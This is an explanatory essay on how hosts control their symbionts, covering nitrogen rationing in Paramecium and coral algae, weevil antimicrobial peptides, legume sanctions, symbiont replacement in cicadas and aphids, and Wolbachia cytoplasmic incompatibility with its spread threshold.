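Bacteriocytes have evolved independently many times in invertebrates. They limit the space in which bacteria can multiply and are the only place where the host tolerates them. Cereal weevils, beetles that develop inside grains of wheat or rice, carry the bacterium *Sodalis pierantonius*, which replaced an older symbiont and supplies amino acids for the insect's hard outer shell. When researchers injected *Sodalis* into a weevil's body cavity, outside the bacteriocytes, the insect switched on its genes for antimicrobial peptides, small proteins that kill microbes or stop their growth. Carpenter ants reacted to their own symbiont, *Blochmannia*, much as they react to an infection.

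Confinement also protects the bacteria from the host's own immune system, which could attack them elsewhere in its body. In *Efficient compartmentalization in insect bacteriomes protects symbiotic bacteria from host immune system*, researchers exposed weevils to fragments of bacterial cell wall, which insects treat as a sign of infection. The bacteriome helped produce antimicrobial peptides, but the peptides stayed outside it, and the symbionts' gene activity did not change.

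### Rationing

Some of the best measurements of what each partner gains come from *Paramecium bursaria*, a single-celled freshwater organism, and *Chlorella*, the green alga that lives inside it. The alga supplies sugar and oxygen from photosynthesis, and the host supplies nitrogen. The two can live apart, so Lowe, Minter and colleagues (2016) grew each with and without the other, at light levels from darkness to 48 micromoles of photons per square metre per second (*Shining a Light on Exploitative Host Control in a Photosynthetic Endosymbiosis*).

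Hosts without algae grew at the same rate at every light level. Hosts with algae died off in the dark and gained nothing from the algae at intermediate light. At the highest light level, they grew about five times as fast as hosts without algae when food was scarce, and about twice as fast when it was plentiful.

The number of algae per host peaked at low light and was lowest at the highest light. Strong light can slow algal growth, so the team also grew *Chlorella* outside its hosts under the same conditions. These algae became more abundant as the light increased, so the host is the more likely cause of the drop. In brighter light, each alga makes more sugar, so the host needs fewer algae and can give them less nitrogen.

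Lowe and colleagues compared the abundance of the algae rather than their growth rates, and the gap between captive and free algae appeared at high light. Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues (2019) made a stronger claim in *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses*, stating that free algae grow faster than captive ones at every light level. In the 2016 experiment, captive algae photosynthesised less efficiently than free algae at every light level. This suggests a shortage of nitrogen, which photosynthetic machinery needs in large amounts, although the team could not measure the flow of nitrogen directly. Both partners did not benefit together in any of the conditions tested.

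Unlike *Buchnera*, *Chlorella* can live outside its host. This improves its terms only if it can leave, and the host encloses each alga in a membrane. Some algae escaped and formed small free-living populations, but only in light too weak for the host to benefit from its algae. No free-living populations appeared in the brightest light, where an alga would have gained most from leaving.

In some strains of *Paramecium*, according to Sørensen and colleagues, the host cannot live without its alga, but the alga can live without the host. Bargaining theory would predict excellent terms for such an alga if the host could not easily replace it. Yet the costs, benefits and host control followed similar patterns in strains from widely separated places. If those patterns also hold in the strains where only the host is dependent, being necessary apparently does not bring the alga better terms, and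 this is close to a direct test of that question.

A population of algae inside a reef-building coral takes 70 to 100 days to double, while the same kind of algae living freely takes about 3 days. The coral keeps its algae short of nitrogen, and they pass the coral about 95% of the products of their photosynthesis.

Aphids appear to control *Buchnera* by rationing its raw materials. *Buchnera* makes amino acids from simpler compounds from the aphid, and metabolic models indicate that this supply largely determines how much it makes. Whittle and colleagues describe a proposed feedback for the amino acid arginine. When arginine accumulates in the aphid's blood, it interferes with the transport of glutamine, a raw material, into the bacteriocytes. *Buchnera* then receives less glutamine and makes less arginine.

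Less arginine in the blood would let more glutamine into the bacteriocytes, so in principle this feedback would also reward bacteria for withholding arginine. But the extra glutamine would reach productive bacteria as well as those that withhold arginine, and it isn't clear that it would help the bacteria multiply.

The host's need can also affect how many symbionts it carries. Tsetse flies feed only on blood and rely on the bacterium *Wigglesworthia* for B vitamins. When researchers added a form of vitamin B1 to the flies' food, the density of *Wigglesworthia* fell. The bargaining model would predict this drop because the host had another source of the vitamin, though the added vitamin may have affected the bacteria directly. Aphids on a nitrogen-rich diet, by contrast, carried more *Buchnera*. They were growing faster and probably needed more of the amino acids that the diet still lacked.

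### Stopping symbionts from dividing

Cereal weevils make an antimicrobial peptide called coleoptericin-A. Login and colleagues (2011), in *Antimicrobial peptides keep insect endosymbionts under control*, found that it stops *Sodalis* bacteria from dividing inside the bacteriocytes, so they grow into giant filaments. When the researchers silenced the weevil's gene for the peptide, the bacteria became smaller, escaped from the bacteriocytes and spread into the insect's tissues.

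*Endosymbiont Tolerance and Control within Insect Hosts*, a review of this work, suggests that the peptide probably works by entering the bacterium through proteins in its outer membrane and then binding to GroEL, a protein that helps other proteins fold. *E. coli* cells also become giants when their GroEL gene is faulty or when researchers treat them with low doses of the peptide.

The silencing experiment is stronger evidence of host control than a change in symbiont numbers on a new diet, because the experiment removed a single host product and the bacteria then escaped. A change in numbers on a new diet could have several causes.

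In older partnerships, hosts may also control their symbionts' division. *Blochmannia* has no known mechanism for starting to copy its DNA, and *Wigglesworthia* lacks a key gene for doing so, so their hosts presumably govern the process. Whittle and colleagues suggest that this control may be a by-product of hosts making up for their symbionts' broken genes. That can't easily explain coleoptericin-A, because *Sodalis* still has a genome of about 4.5 million base pairs, close to the size of *E. coli*'s. *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles* cites the weevil as evidence that hosts can target even a recently acquired symbiont with their own proteins. Weevils may have had coleoptericin-A before they acquired *Sodalis*, since antibodies against it also react with material from the older symbiont, *Nardonella*, in a related beetle.

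Some plants sterilise their symbionts. Legumes, the family of peas, beans and clover, house bacteria called rhizobia in root swellings called nodules. The rhizobia convert nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. In *Medicago truncatula*, a relative of alfalfa, the rhizobia in the nodule's cells grow long, copy their chromosomes without dividing and permanently lose the ability to reproduce.

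Willem Van de Velde and colleagues showed in 2010 that peptides from the plant cause this change. In a *Medicago* mutant that could not deliver the peptides to the bacteria, the rhizobia did not change. When the researchers engineered a legume that normally lacks these peptides to produce them, its rhizobia showed signs of the same change. The peptides resemble antimicrobial ones, so a plant and a beetle have separately come to control their partners with what look like modified antimicrobial defenses. Hoang, Salguero-Gómez and colleagues (2024), in *The impacts of host association and perturbation on symbiont fitness*, point out that the changed bacteria are at an evolutionary dead end even if they escape when the plant dies.

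Other hosts let symbionts divide but remove dividing cells. Some relatives of corals, for example, expel dividing algae more readily than non-dividing ones.

### Digestion

A host can recover some of the resources it has given its symbionts by digesting them. In winged pea aphids, the number of *Buchnera* falls around the final moult, when the flight muscles grow quickly. The aphid's cells break down some of the bacteria, which probably provides material for the muscles and reduces the amount of food the symbionts need.

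Cereal weevils go further and digest their gut symbionts. In *Insects Recycle Endosymbionts when the Benefit Is Over*, Vigneron and colleagues (2014) followed *Sodalis* bacteria in the guts of young adult weevils. The bacteria multiply enormously after the adult moult, while the insect is building its cuticle. Once the cuticle is complete, the weevil's cells digest them by autophagy, the process by which cells break down their own contents. Vigneron and colleagues interpreted both the growth and the digestion as the host adjusting its symbionts to its needs.

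Later experiments support only half of that interpretation. Dell'Aglio, Lacotte and colleagues (2023), in *Weevil Carbohydrate Intake Triggers Endosymbiont Proliferation*, took weevil pupae out of their grains and controlled what the young adults ate. The boom came later in weevils that began feeding later, and pure starch was enough to trigger it. When the team used antibiotics to prevent most of the boom, weevils on wheat still built a normal cuticle and had as many offspring as usual.

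The boom could also be dangerous. When Dell'Aglio and colleagues fed weevils and then starved them just as the bacteria were multiplying, 30% of the weevils died. The same treatment caused no extra deaths among weevils without symbionts. They suggest that the host may be unable to control how much energy the bacteria take at this stage, or that the bacteria may briefly act like pathogens. They still attribute the clearance and the overall number of bacteria to the host. The weevil therefore seems to control its symbionts well as a larva and again when it destroys them, but less well during the boom in between.

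Weevils on the starch diet kept a small population of gut bacteria at least ten days longer than weevils on wheat. The bacteria were the starch-fed weevils' only source of amino acids, and weevils without symbionts all died on this diet. A greater need for the symbiont apparently delays its removal. This delay benefits the bacteria slightly, though they did nothing to cause it.

Digestion kills individual *Sodalis* bacteria in the weevil's gut but may do little harm to their lineage. *Sodalis* also lives in the weevil's ovaries, where the host does not destroy it, and those bacteria pass to the next generation. An article in National Geographic compares the gut bacteria to worker ants, which die without reproducing while the queen passes on the genes they share. Because the gut and ovary bacteria are clones or very close relatives, a gene for serving the host and then dying could still spread.

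### Do hosts reward symbionts for what they produce?

Legumes pick up rhizobia from the soil, so one plant usually houses several strains. Klein and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evolution of manipulative microbial behaviors* that this encourages cheating. Cooperating uses up a microbe's resources, and if the plant rewards all of its microbes together, a strain that contributes nothing still shares the rewards.

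In 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues tested whether soybeans penalize rhizobia that don't fix nitrogen. They took a strain that normally cooperates and replaced the air around its nodules with a mixture of argon and oxygen, which left the rhizobia almost no nitrogen to fix. They did this to whole root systems, to half of a plant's roots and to individual nodules. At all three scales, these rhizobia reproduced only about half as much as those that could fix nitrogen. The plants seemed to reduce the oxygen supply to the unproductive nodules, which may be how they imposed the penalty.

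Biologists call such penalties sanctions. Both treatments used the same strain, so no other difference between cheaters and cooperators could explain the result. The experiment is also clear evidence that a soybean penalizes rhizobia that stop supplying nitrogen. The plant needs nitrogen, but it can get it from other nodules. However, the experiment cut nitrogen fixation almost to nothing, and a plant might not detect a strain that gives slightly less. The plant also penalizes whole nodules, so a cheater that shares a nodule with productive rhizobia could escape the penalty.

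*Paramecium* may reward its algae in a similar way. If researchers keep it in the dark or block photosynthesis with chemicals, it eventually digests or expels its *Chlorella*. Sørensen and colleagues also describe how the host might reward individual algae. *Chlorella* releases mostly maltose, a sugar that the host could break down into glucose, and glucose increases the alga's uptake of serine, an amino acid that contains nitrogen. An alga that released more sugar might then receive more nitrogen. Researchers have measured the effect of glucose on serine uptake, but the idea that the host uses this effect to reward algae is only a hypothesis.

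Other evidence also suggests that hosts do not always sanction symbionts that fail to benefit them. Dell'Aglio and colleagues cite experiments in which algae with impaired photosynthesis could still colonise some relatives of corals and multiply there. At least in those hosts, algae can apparently persist without providing the usual benefits of photosynthesis.

Biologists also disagree about what sanctions explain. Sørensen and colleagues accept that sanctions help to stabilise some established partnerships, but doubt that they can explain how most partnerships began, since a new pair has had no time to evolve complex safeguards. One possible answer, which they trace to the ecologist Megan Frederickson, is that hosts had suitable responses before the partnership began. A plant that already puts fewer resources into unproductive roots, for example, would penalise bad rhizobia without having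 evolved to do so. Sørensen and colleagues think this is unlikely to be true in general.

The dispute matters because in some models, conditional reward determines which partner gains the advantage. However, a host may not need conditional reward to control strictly inherited symbionts such as *Buchnera*, because a strain that harms its host also reduces its own chances of being passed on.

### Does the symbiont benefit at all?

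Patrick Keeling and John McCutcheon argued in 2017 that biologists are too quick to call these relationships mutualisms, in which both partners gain. In their view, many are better described as exploitation or power struggles, in which each side gets what it can and stability does not show that both benefit. The *Paramecium* experiments fit this description well, since the partnership lasts even though the host is evidently profiting from algae that would do better alone.

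Symbionts can also exploit their hosts. Sørensen and colleagues cite a reconstruction of the ancestry of 42 beneficial bacterial symbionts, in which 32 were inferred to have begun as parasites and nine as mutualists. Lynch and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that the balance usually favours exploitation by the symbiont.

Like Drew and colleagues, Garcia and Gerardo point out that researchers seldom compare how symbionts fare with and without hosts (*The symbiont side of symbiosis*, 2014). They suggest that a symbiont with no known benefit from its host may be more like a prisoner or a farmed crop than an equal partner. Even a large population inside hosts would not settle whether the symbiont benefits. Ranching, for example, has multiplied cattle, but most of the animals die before they breed.

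Hoang and colleagues later searched the literature for such comparisons and found 20 usable ones, from 11 studies. On average, living with a host had no significant effect on how well symbionts did. The results varied enormously and the sample was small, so the effect may not be zero, but there is little evidence here for the usual assumption that symbionts benefit.

The best case for a benefit to symbionts comes from the bobtail squid, which takes up the glowing bacterium *Vibrio fischeri* from seawater. Garcia and Gerardo describe an experiment that compared strains common in wild squid with strains rare there. Both kinds grew equally well in squid and in filtered seawater. In unfiltered seawater, which contains predators and competitors, the common strains declined sharply. The squid therefore seems to be a refuge for these strains. They can also leave it, since the squid expels about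 95% of its bacteria every day. The bacteria with the clearest benefit are thus ones that the host regularly releases. However, this kind of test could not have shown a benefit for symbionts that can't live outside a host.

The squid result suggests that the *Paramecium* experiments make living free look better than it is, because a laboratory flask contains nothing that eats *Chlorella*. Lowe and colleagues concede that parasites and predators could make life inside the host more worthwhile in nature, and other researchers have proposed that the host shelters its algae from viruses and damaging light. *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* adds that algae could benefit if a host were their only chance of surviving harsh conditions. The difference in growth rates between free algae and those in corals also greatly overstates what an alga loses by living in a coral. An alga in a coral takes 70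 days to double. A free alga that doubled every 3 days would have about ten million descendants in that time, but no alga in the sea keeps up that rate for long.

No such comparison is possible for symbionts that can't live alone, such as *Buchnera*. Their dependence doesn't prove that they benefit, either, since a symbiont can come to need a host that has never benefited it.

Part of the disagreement is about what to compare life in the host with. In Richard Law and Ulf Dieckmann's 1998 model, a host captures a free-living "victim", which can use resources to defend itself. If defence takes enough resources, the victim reproduces faster inside the host than outside it. By that measure the victim benefits, and selection on both partners can then favour passing the victim from parent to offspring along with the host. But the victim would have done better still if the host had never existed,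 and once it is inherited this way, it has little chance of getting out.

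## Can a host replace a symbiont it cannot live without?

An aphid that loses *Buchnera* becomes sterile, so it leaves no descendants that could acquire a substitute. An aphid lineage can still lose *Buchnera* if another microbe is already doing its work. Several groups of insects have replaced partners that their ancestors carried for tens of millions of years.

Under both bargaining rules described earlier, a symbiont's share cannot exceed what the host would lose by replacing it. The easier a symbiont is to replace, therefore, the less it can gain from being necessary.

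### Four routes to losing a symbiont

A new symbiont can take over the old one's functions directly, or it can share them at first and displace the old one later. The host may also acquire the necessary genes itself, or its diet may change so that it no longer needs what the old symbiont provided.

Adelgids, small relatives of aphids that live on conifers, seem to have lost symbionts by the gradual route. *Dynamic Acquisition and Loss of Dual-Obligate Symbionts in the Plant-Sap-Feeding Adelgidae* calls the older partner in each pair "senior" and the newer one "junior". In its reconstruction, a relative of *Serratia* became the senior partner in the adelgids that feed on fir, Douglas fir and larch. A junior partner, *Vallotia*, later joined it in the ancestor of the Douglas fir and larch feeders. In the larch feeders, the *Serratia* relative then disappeared, *Vallotia* became the senior partner,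 and another bacterium joined it. This history is a hypothesis, but it would explain how a host could lose a partner it needed without going short of nutrients.

There is less evidence that hosts lose symbionts after acquiring their genes. Leaf beetles, which include the tortoise beetles that host *Stammera*, need enzymes to digest plant cell walls. Some species make these enzymes themselves and others get them from symbionts. The Max Planck Society's *Symbioses and gene transfer in leaf beetles* describes a comparison of 74 species, which found that bacterial genes had often moved into the beetles' genomes. In a statement from the Beutenberg Campus in Jena, the biologist Martin Kaltenpoth suggests that a beetle that gets pectinase, the enzyme for digesting pectin, from a symbiont loses its own gene for it. The symbiont's gene may later move into the beetle's genome, and the symbiont may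 then disappear. Kaltenpoth adds that this process needs more study. Mealybugs and psyllids, by contrast, use acquired genes to keep damaged symbionts functioning.

A change of diet may have ended some partnerships in scale insects, which are small, mostly immobile plant feeders. Some feed on phloem, the sugary sap that aphids also drink, and others on the contents of plant cells, a more balanced food. Choi, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Parallel evolution of Bacteroidota as long-term endosymbionts of insects* that these insects may lose symbionts when they switch to cell contents and acquire new ones when they return to sap.

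How much a host needs its symbiont can depend on what the host eats. One weevil that feeds on sweet potatoes belongs to a lineage that has carried the bacterium *Nardonella* for more than 125 million years. When researchers removed the bacterium, the weevils still grew up and reproduced, though less well. *Biological Role of Nardonella Endosymbiont in Its Weevil Host* points out that people have bred the sweet potato to be nutritious and low in toxins. *Nardonella* may still be essential when the weevil eats wild plants.

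### Displacing an ancient symbiont in the laboratory

The saw-toothed grain beetle carries the bacterium *Shikimatogenerans* in two pairs of bacteriomes. The bacterium makes a compound that the beetle converts into tyrosine, which it uses to harden and darken its shell. In *Experimental Sodalis infection eliminates ancient insect symbiont*, researchers injected female beetles with *Sodalis praecaptivus*, a free-living relative of the symbionts of cereal weevils and feather lice. Doctors had first found this species in a hand wound caused by a tree branch.

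Each female received about 6,000 bacteria, which carried a gene for a red fluorescent protein so that the researchers could see them in living beetles. A week later, the population had grown to about 15 million, based on a count of one bacterial gene. *Sodalis* had spread through the body and entered the ovaries, and 93.75% of the offspring of infected mothers inherited it. Infected fathers did not pass it on.

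The newcomer harmed the beetles. Of the uninfected controls, 80% survived the 80 days of observation. More than half of the infected beetles were dead by day 50, and almost none reached day 80. Infected females also produced fewer larvae. Their adult offspring had paler shells, a sign of tyrosine shortage, although the shells were no thinner than usual.

*Sodalis* also invaded the bacteriomes. At first, the number of *Shikimatogenerans* did not fall, but where the two bacteria shared a cell, *Shikimatogenerans* became swollen and misshapen. Two of the 12 infected offspring examined under the microscope had lost *Shikimatogenerans*. In the third generation, all six infected specimens, five adults and a pupa, had lost it. Uninfected beetles still had theirs after eight to ten generations.

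The beetles responded to the infection by turning up many of their immune genes, but *Shikimatogenerans* barely responded. None of its genes met the study's threshold of a statistically significant change in activity of at least twofold. The largest change was a 1.68-fold increase in a gene for breaking down the amino acid proline, perhaps because the bacterium was starving. Like many symbionts with reduced genomes, *Shikimatogenerans* has lost the genes for the proteins that normally switch other genes on and off. It also lacks a cell wall.

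The researchers think the two bacteria probably competed for food. *Shikimatogenerans* can make almost nothing for itself, so the beetle has to supply its bacteriomes with nutrients, which *Sodalis* could also use. If this explanation is right, *Shikimatogenerans*'s dependence helped feed the bacterium that displaced it. The beetle's immune response may have added to the damage.

Bargaining theory assumes that a party leaves only for something better. These beetles ended up with *Sodalis*, a worse partner than *Shikimatogenerans*, so the original symbiont's greater value to the host did not protect it. Selection among beetles might have protected it over a longer period, because *Sodalis* spread only from mother to offspring and reduced the beetles' survival and reproduction. In a mixed population, uninfected beetles would probably have outbred infected ones.

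The study sets four conditions for a full replacement. The newcomer must persist in the host, it must pass reliably to offspring, the old symbiont must disappear, and the newcomer must evolve a net benefit and take over the old symbiont's role. *Sodalis* met only the first three. The beetles could also survive in the laboratory without *Shikimatogenerans*, at least where the air was not too dry and they had few enemies. An insect that could not reproduce without its symbiont would not have reached a third generation unless *Sodalis* took over the symbiont's role. The third-generation sample was also small, consisting of the six infected beetles still alive.

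The outcome also depends on the combination of bacteria and host. In fruit flies, the same strain of *Sodalis* did not pass to offspring. In maize weevils, which already carry *Sodalis pierantonius*, this strain passed to offspring less efficiently when the native symbiont was present, and the two could not stably coexist. Researchers still achieved a working replacement in maize weevils by engineering *S. praecaptivus* to produce and release extra tyrosine.

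### Replacement in nature

The most thorough evidence of natural replacement comes from cicadas. Cicadas typically get most of their essential amino acids from *Sulcia*, and two more, plus two vitamins, from *Hodgkinia*. In *Recurrent symbiont recruitment from fungal parasites in cicadas* (2018), Matsuura, Moriyama and colleagues examined 219 cicadas from 24 Japanese species. All 24 species had *Sulcia*, but only nine had *Hodgkinia*. The other 15 carried yeast-like fungi, which were also present in the developing eggs.

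Matsuura and colleagues compared the family trees of the cicadas and the fungi. They inferred that fungi had replaced *Hodgkinia* at least three times, and that other fungi had in turn replaced these at least three times. *Dataset for co-phylogenetic analysis of Cicadas and their symbionts* (2025) raises these minimums to seven losses of *Hodgkinia* and 18 replacements of one fungus by another.

Weevils have replaced *Nardonella* at least twice, according to *Diversification of endosymbiosis* (2013). The bacterium *Curculioniphilus* replaced it in one group, and a relative of *Sodalis* did so in the cereal weevils. *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles* dates the switch in cereal weevils to 20 million years ago. *Nardonella* had been in weevils for more than 100 million years by then.

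Aphids can replace even *Buchnera*, their obligate symbiont. *Changing partners in an obligate symbiosis* (Koga, Tsuchida and Fukatsu, 2003) found that a facultative symbiont could compensate for its loss. In nature, yeast-like fungi have replaced *Buchnera* in one group of aphids, and a bacterium from a different phylum has replaced it in the genus *Geopemphigus*. *Evolutionary loss and replacement of Buchnera, the obligate endosymbiont of aphids* (Chong and Moran, 2018) presents the genome sequence of the *Geopemphigus* bacterium, which has lost many genes but can still make amino acids and vitamins, as *Buchnera* does.

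Scale insects have changed partners so often that they have no single ancient symbiont comparable to *Buchnera*. Choi and colleagues analysed DNA from 41 species and found that bacteria of the phylum Bacteroidota had become long-term symbionts at least ten separate times. Three of these lineages have probably lasted between 60 and 160 million years. Other scale insects lost their Bacteroidota, and other bacteria or fungi replaced them. Some scale insects later acquired new Bacteroidota related to the ones their ancestors had lost. Choi and colleagues suggest that a host may remain suited to a certain kind of bacterium after losing a particular lineage. If so, a long partnership can prepare the host for the old symbiont's relatives without benefiting the lineage that was lost.

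Replacement probably also happens outside insects. Some blood-feeding leeches of the genus *Haementeria* carry *Providencia* bacteria, which make the B vitamins that blood lacks. *Discovery of a novel symbiotic lineage associated with a hematophagous leech* (Sosa-Jiménez, Kvist and colleagues, 2024) reports a different bacterium in a related leech from Panama. This bacterium has nearly complete sets of genes for making B vitamins, and its larger, less damaged genome suggests that it arrived more recently.

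### How common is replacement?

Replacement is widespread across insects, but its overall rate is hard to estimate. Some lineages change partners repeatedly and others almost never do. Matsuura and colleagues estimate that *Sulcia*'s partnership with cicadas and their relatives is about 260 million years old, while *Diversity and genomics of bacteriome-associated symbionts in treehopper Darthula hardwickii* gives an age of around 340 million. *Unity Makes Strength*, a 2019 review, reports that insects have rarely lost *Sulcia* or *Buchnera* but have lost *Sulcia*'s bacterial companions many times.

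*Sulcia* and *Hodgkinia* live in the same cicadas, so the host's diet and habits are the same for both. The cicadas need nutrients from both, so need alone can't explain why they have repeatedly lost *Hodgkinia* and kept *Sulcia*. *Sulcia* supplies more of the amino acids, which may make it harder to replace. Its genome has also kept nearly the same structure across cicada species, while *Hodgkinia*'s appears to have fragmented in all six of the Japanese species that Matsuura and colleagues checked.

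Hosts can lose *Sulcia*. In *Fungal and bacterial endosymbionts of eared leafhoppers of the subfamily Ledrinae*, Nishino, Tanahashi and colleagues describe leafhoppers in which a fungus replaced *Sulcia*'s companion and *Sulcia* later disappeared. Planthoppers have also lost *Sulcia* several times, and many of the species Michalik and colleagues sampled no longer have its companion *Vidania*.

Two biases complicate any estimate of how often replacement happens. The first is that biologists mostly study partnerships that have survived. If a partnership has the same chance *p* of ending in each million years, its chance of lasting *t* million years is (1 − *p*)^*t*.

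| Chance of ending per million years | Intact after 100 million years | Intact after 260 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 77% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 27% |
| 1% | 37% | 7% |
| 2% | 13% | 0.5% |

If 100 partnerships began 260 million years ago and each had a 1% chance of ending per million years, about seven would remain today. A biologist who studied only those seven might think that such partnerships hardly ever end, even though about 93 had ended.

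This bias probably doesn't explain all of *Sulcia*'s record. The insects that inherited *Sulcia* have split into many branches, and each could have lost it separately. At a 1% chance of loss per million years, only a small minority of today's branches would still have it. Losses are rare, so the true rate among surviving insects is probably much lower.

The second bias comes from host extinction. If ten insect lineages lost a necessary symbiont and only two acquired a substitute in time, the other eight would probably have died out. Biologists today would find only the two survivors, and it would look as though hosts that lose a symbiont always find another. Sosa-Jiménez and colleagues write that when a symbiont's genome fails, the partnership may break down, the symbiont may be replaced, or a second symbiont may arrive and make up for the loss. Matsuura and colleagues suggest that symbionts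 with the smallest genomes may be near extinction, potentially along with their hosts.

At least one weevil lineage seems to have lost its symbionts and survived without a substitute. *Endosymbiont Phylogenesis in the Dryophthoridae Weevils* examined 19 species of one weevil family and found symbionts in specialised cells in all of them except *Sitophilus linearis*, a close relative of the grain weevils. The ancestors of *S. linearis* presumably had symbionts too.

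The first bias makes partnerships look more durable than they are, and the second makes necessary symbionts look easier to replace. The second could also make losses of *Sulcia* look rarer than they were. If most insects that lost *Sulcia* died out, few living species would show the loss, even if it had been fairly frequent. *Sulcia*'s long survival would then partly reflect how deadly its loss was. If the host can't survive that loss, it has no good alternative, which raises the symbiont's share under the bargaining rules, but this doesn't show that *Sulcia* ever received better terms.

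### What made replacement possible

Young cicadas spend years underground, where they often meet potential replacements for their symbionts. These are *Ophiocordyceps*, a group of fungi that infect and kill insects. More than 30 of the roughly 240 species of these fungi and their close relatives known from Japan attack cicadas. The cicadas' symbiotic fungi are close relatives of these parasites, and Matsuura and colleagues conclude that the symbionts evolved from the parasites, probably several times. Before it kills an insect, the parasite multiplies in the insect's body fluid as yeast-like cells that look much like the symbionts. A less harmful strain might have stayed in this form without killing its host.

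One of these fungi, from the cicada *Meimuna opalifera*, seems to have become a symbiont recently. It is the only one of the fungi from six cicada species that the team could grow in the laboratory. It has about 7,000 genes, including those for making all the amino acids and B vitamins, so it can do more than replace *Hodgkinia*. Matsuura and colleagues think getting into the eggs may have been the harder step.

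The host also needed a working symbiont throughout the replacement. Matsuura and colleagues found no individual with both *Hodgkinia* and a fungus, so any overlap was probably brief or rare. The 2025 cicada dataset reports *Hodgkinia* living inside the cells of *Sulcia* while a fungus was replacing it. Those cells were interpreted as a refuge for *Hodgkinia*.

In cereal weevils, the newcomer came from *Sodalis*, a group of bacteria that readily colonise insects. In *Independent and repeated acquisition of Sodalis endosymbiotic bacteria*, Soto-Patiño, Walden and colleagues (2025) searched DNA from 1,020 feather lice and found *Sodalis* in 228, spread across 57 genera. The repeated acquisitions seen in dove lice therefore extend to many other feather lice. According to *Symbiotic cornucopia of the monophagous planthopper Ommatidiotus dissimilis*, *Sodalis* usually becomes a partner by replacing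 an earlier symbiont, and similar bacteria have replaced ancient symbionts in some spittlebugs.

The grain beetle experiment suggests why *Sodalis* is so successful. Its most active genes included those for a molecular syringe that other bacteria use to invade cells. It survived the beetle's immune response and reached the eggs, although it had not evolved in that species. The beetles could live without *Shikimatogenerans* in the laboratory, which gave *Sodalis* time to displace it before providing any benefit. In the wild, a host that needs its symbiont every day would not have that time, so the newcomer would have to be useful from the start or arrive while the old symbiont was still working.

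Aphids often meet the second requirement, because many already carry facultative symbionts that pass from mother to offspring. Some of these compete with *Buchnera*. *Serratia symbiotica*, for example, reduces *Buchnera*'s numbers in pea aphids, perhaps by taking nutrients that *Buchnera* needs. The yeast-like fungi that replaced *Buchnera* in other aphids are related to *Ophiocordyceps* parasites, as are those in cicadas. In scale insects, changes in diet may have created an opportunity for replacement, and new Bacteroidota may have settled more easily because the insects were already suited to hosting them.

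Genome reduction may also make an old symbiont easier to replace, because it leaves fewer functions that a replacement must perform. To replace *Hodgkinia*, a fungus had to supply two amino acids and two vitamins, and many free-living microbes can make all four. *Buchnera* has a larger role. It makes most of the essential amino acids, and aphid embryos need it to develop normally. That may be one reason aphids have rarely replaced it.

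## Can a symbiont make itself necessary and keep power over its host?

A symbiont would be harder to replace if hosts suffered as soon as they lost it, even if it had never done them any good. Several kinds of bacteria harm their hosts in this way when they are lost. The most widespread is *Wolbachia*, which lives inside the cells of about half of all insect species, as well as some spiders, crustaceans and worms.

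Some strains of *Wolbachia* supply bedbugs with B vitamins, and others protect insects against viruses. But *Wolbachia* is best known for distorting its hosts' reproduction, which makes it perhaps the strongest candidate for a symbiont with power over its host.

### How *Wolbachia* distorts reproduction

Mothers pass *Wolbachia* to their offspring in the egg, but fathers generally don't pass it on, so bacteria in a son generally don't reach the next generation. A bacterial mutation that reduces the number of sons a host has can therefore spread if it leads to more infected daughters. Mitochondria are also inherited through the egg, and in some plants they make the male parts sterile.

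Some *Wolbachia* strains turn genetic males into females (feminisation). Others cause parthenogenesis (reproduction without fertilisation). In many wasps, unfertilised eggs normally become sons, but these strains make them develop into daughters. *Intragenomic conflict in populations infected by Parthenogenesis Inducing Wolbachia* models the advantage of infection. If an uninfected female fertilises half of her eggs, half of her offspring are daughters. An infected female has only daughters, so if infection doesn't reduce her total number of offspring, she leaves twice as many daughters. In the model, the population eventually loses sexual reproduction for good. Curing the wasps would then leave them able to produce only sons.

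Male-killing strains kill sons as embryos. Those sons would not have passed the bacteria on anyway, and their infected sisters may benefit from having fewer brothers to compete with for food.

The most common distortion is cytoplasmic incompatibility, in which sperm from infected males kill the eggs of uninfected females. Infected females can mate safely with any male. *Addictive manipulation* (Castelli, Nardi and colleagues, 2024) describes the likely mechanism. Two neighbouring *Wolbachia* genes produce a toxin and an antidote. Sperm from an infected male carry the toxin's effects into the egg, and the embryo usually dies unless the egg contains *Wolbachia* and therefore the antidote.

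### The threshold for spread

Suppose that infection reduces a female's number of eggs by a fraction *s*_f, and that a fraction *s*_h of the embryos die when an infected male mates with an uninfected female. If a share *p* of males carry *Wolbachia*, an uninfected female leaves 1 − *p* × *s*_h times the normal number of offspring. An infected female leaves 1 − *s*_f times the normal number, whichever male she mates with. Infected females do better when *p* × *s*_h is greater than *s*_f, so *Wolbachia* spreads once

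*p* > *s*_f / *s*_h.

This formula, which goes back to Caspari and Watson, assumes that mothers pass the bacteria to all their offspring. If infection lowers fitness by 10% and incompatible matings reduce egg hatch by 50%, the threshold is 0.1/0.5, or a fifth of the population.

| Share of hosts infected | Offspring per 100 normal eggs, uninfected female | Offspring per 100 normal eggs, infected female |
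|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 90 |
| 20% | 90 | 90 |
| 50% | 75 | 90 |
| 90% | 55 | 90 |

An infection that starts at 15% falls to about 14.7% in the next generation and eventually disappears. One that starts at 25% rises to about 25.5%, then climbs faster and faster until nearly every host carries it. If the cost is greater than the loss of hatch, there is no threshold and the infection always declines.

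Public health programmes have used this effect in the mosquito *Aedes aegypti*, which spreads dengue. Researchers gave it a *Wolbachia* strain from fruit flies that makes the mosquito less able to transmit the virus. *Deploying dengue-suppressing Wolbachia* (Turelli and Barton, 2017) treats about 25% as a plausible threshold for this strain. Because the strain kills nearly all the embryos in incompatible matings, that threshold implies that infection lowers the mosquito's fitness by about 25%. Releases in suburbs near Cairns, Australia, raised the infected share above 80% within 12 weeks. *Why Wolbachia-induced cytoplasmic incompatibility is so common* (Turelli, Katznelson and Ginsberg, 2022) reports that the infected share has stayed near 100% for more than a decade with introduced strains of this kind. A symbiont can evidently persist in a population that would be better off without it.

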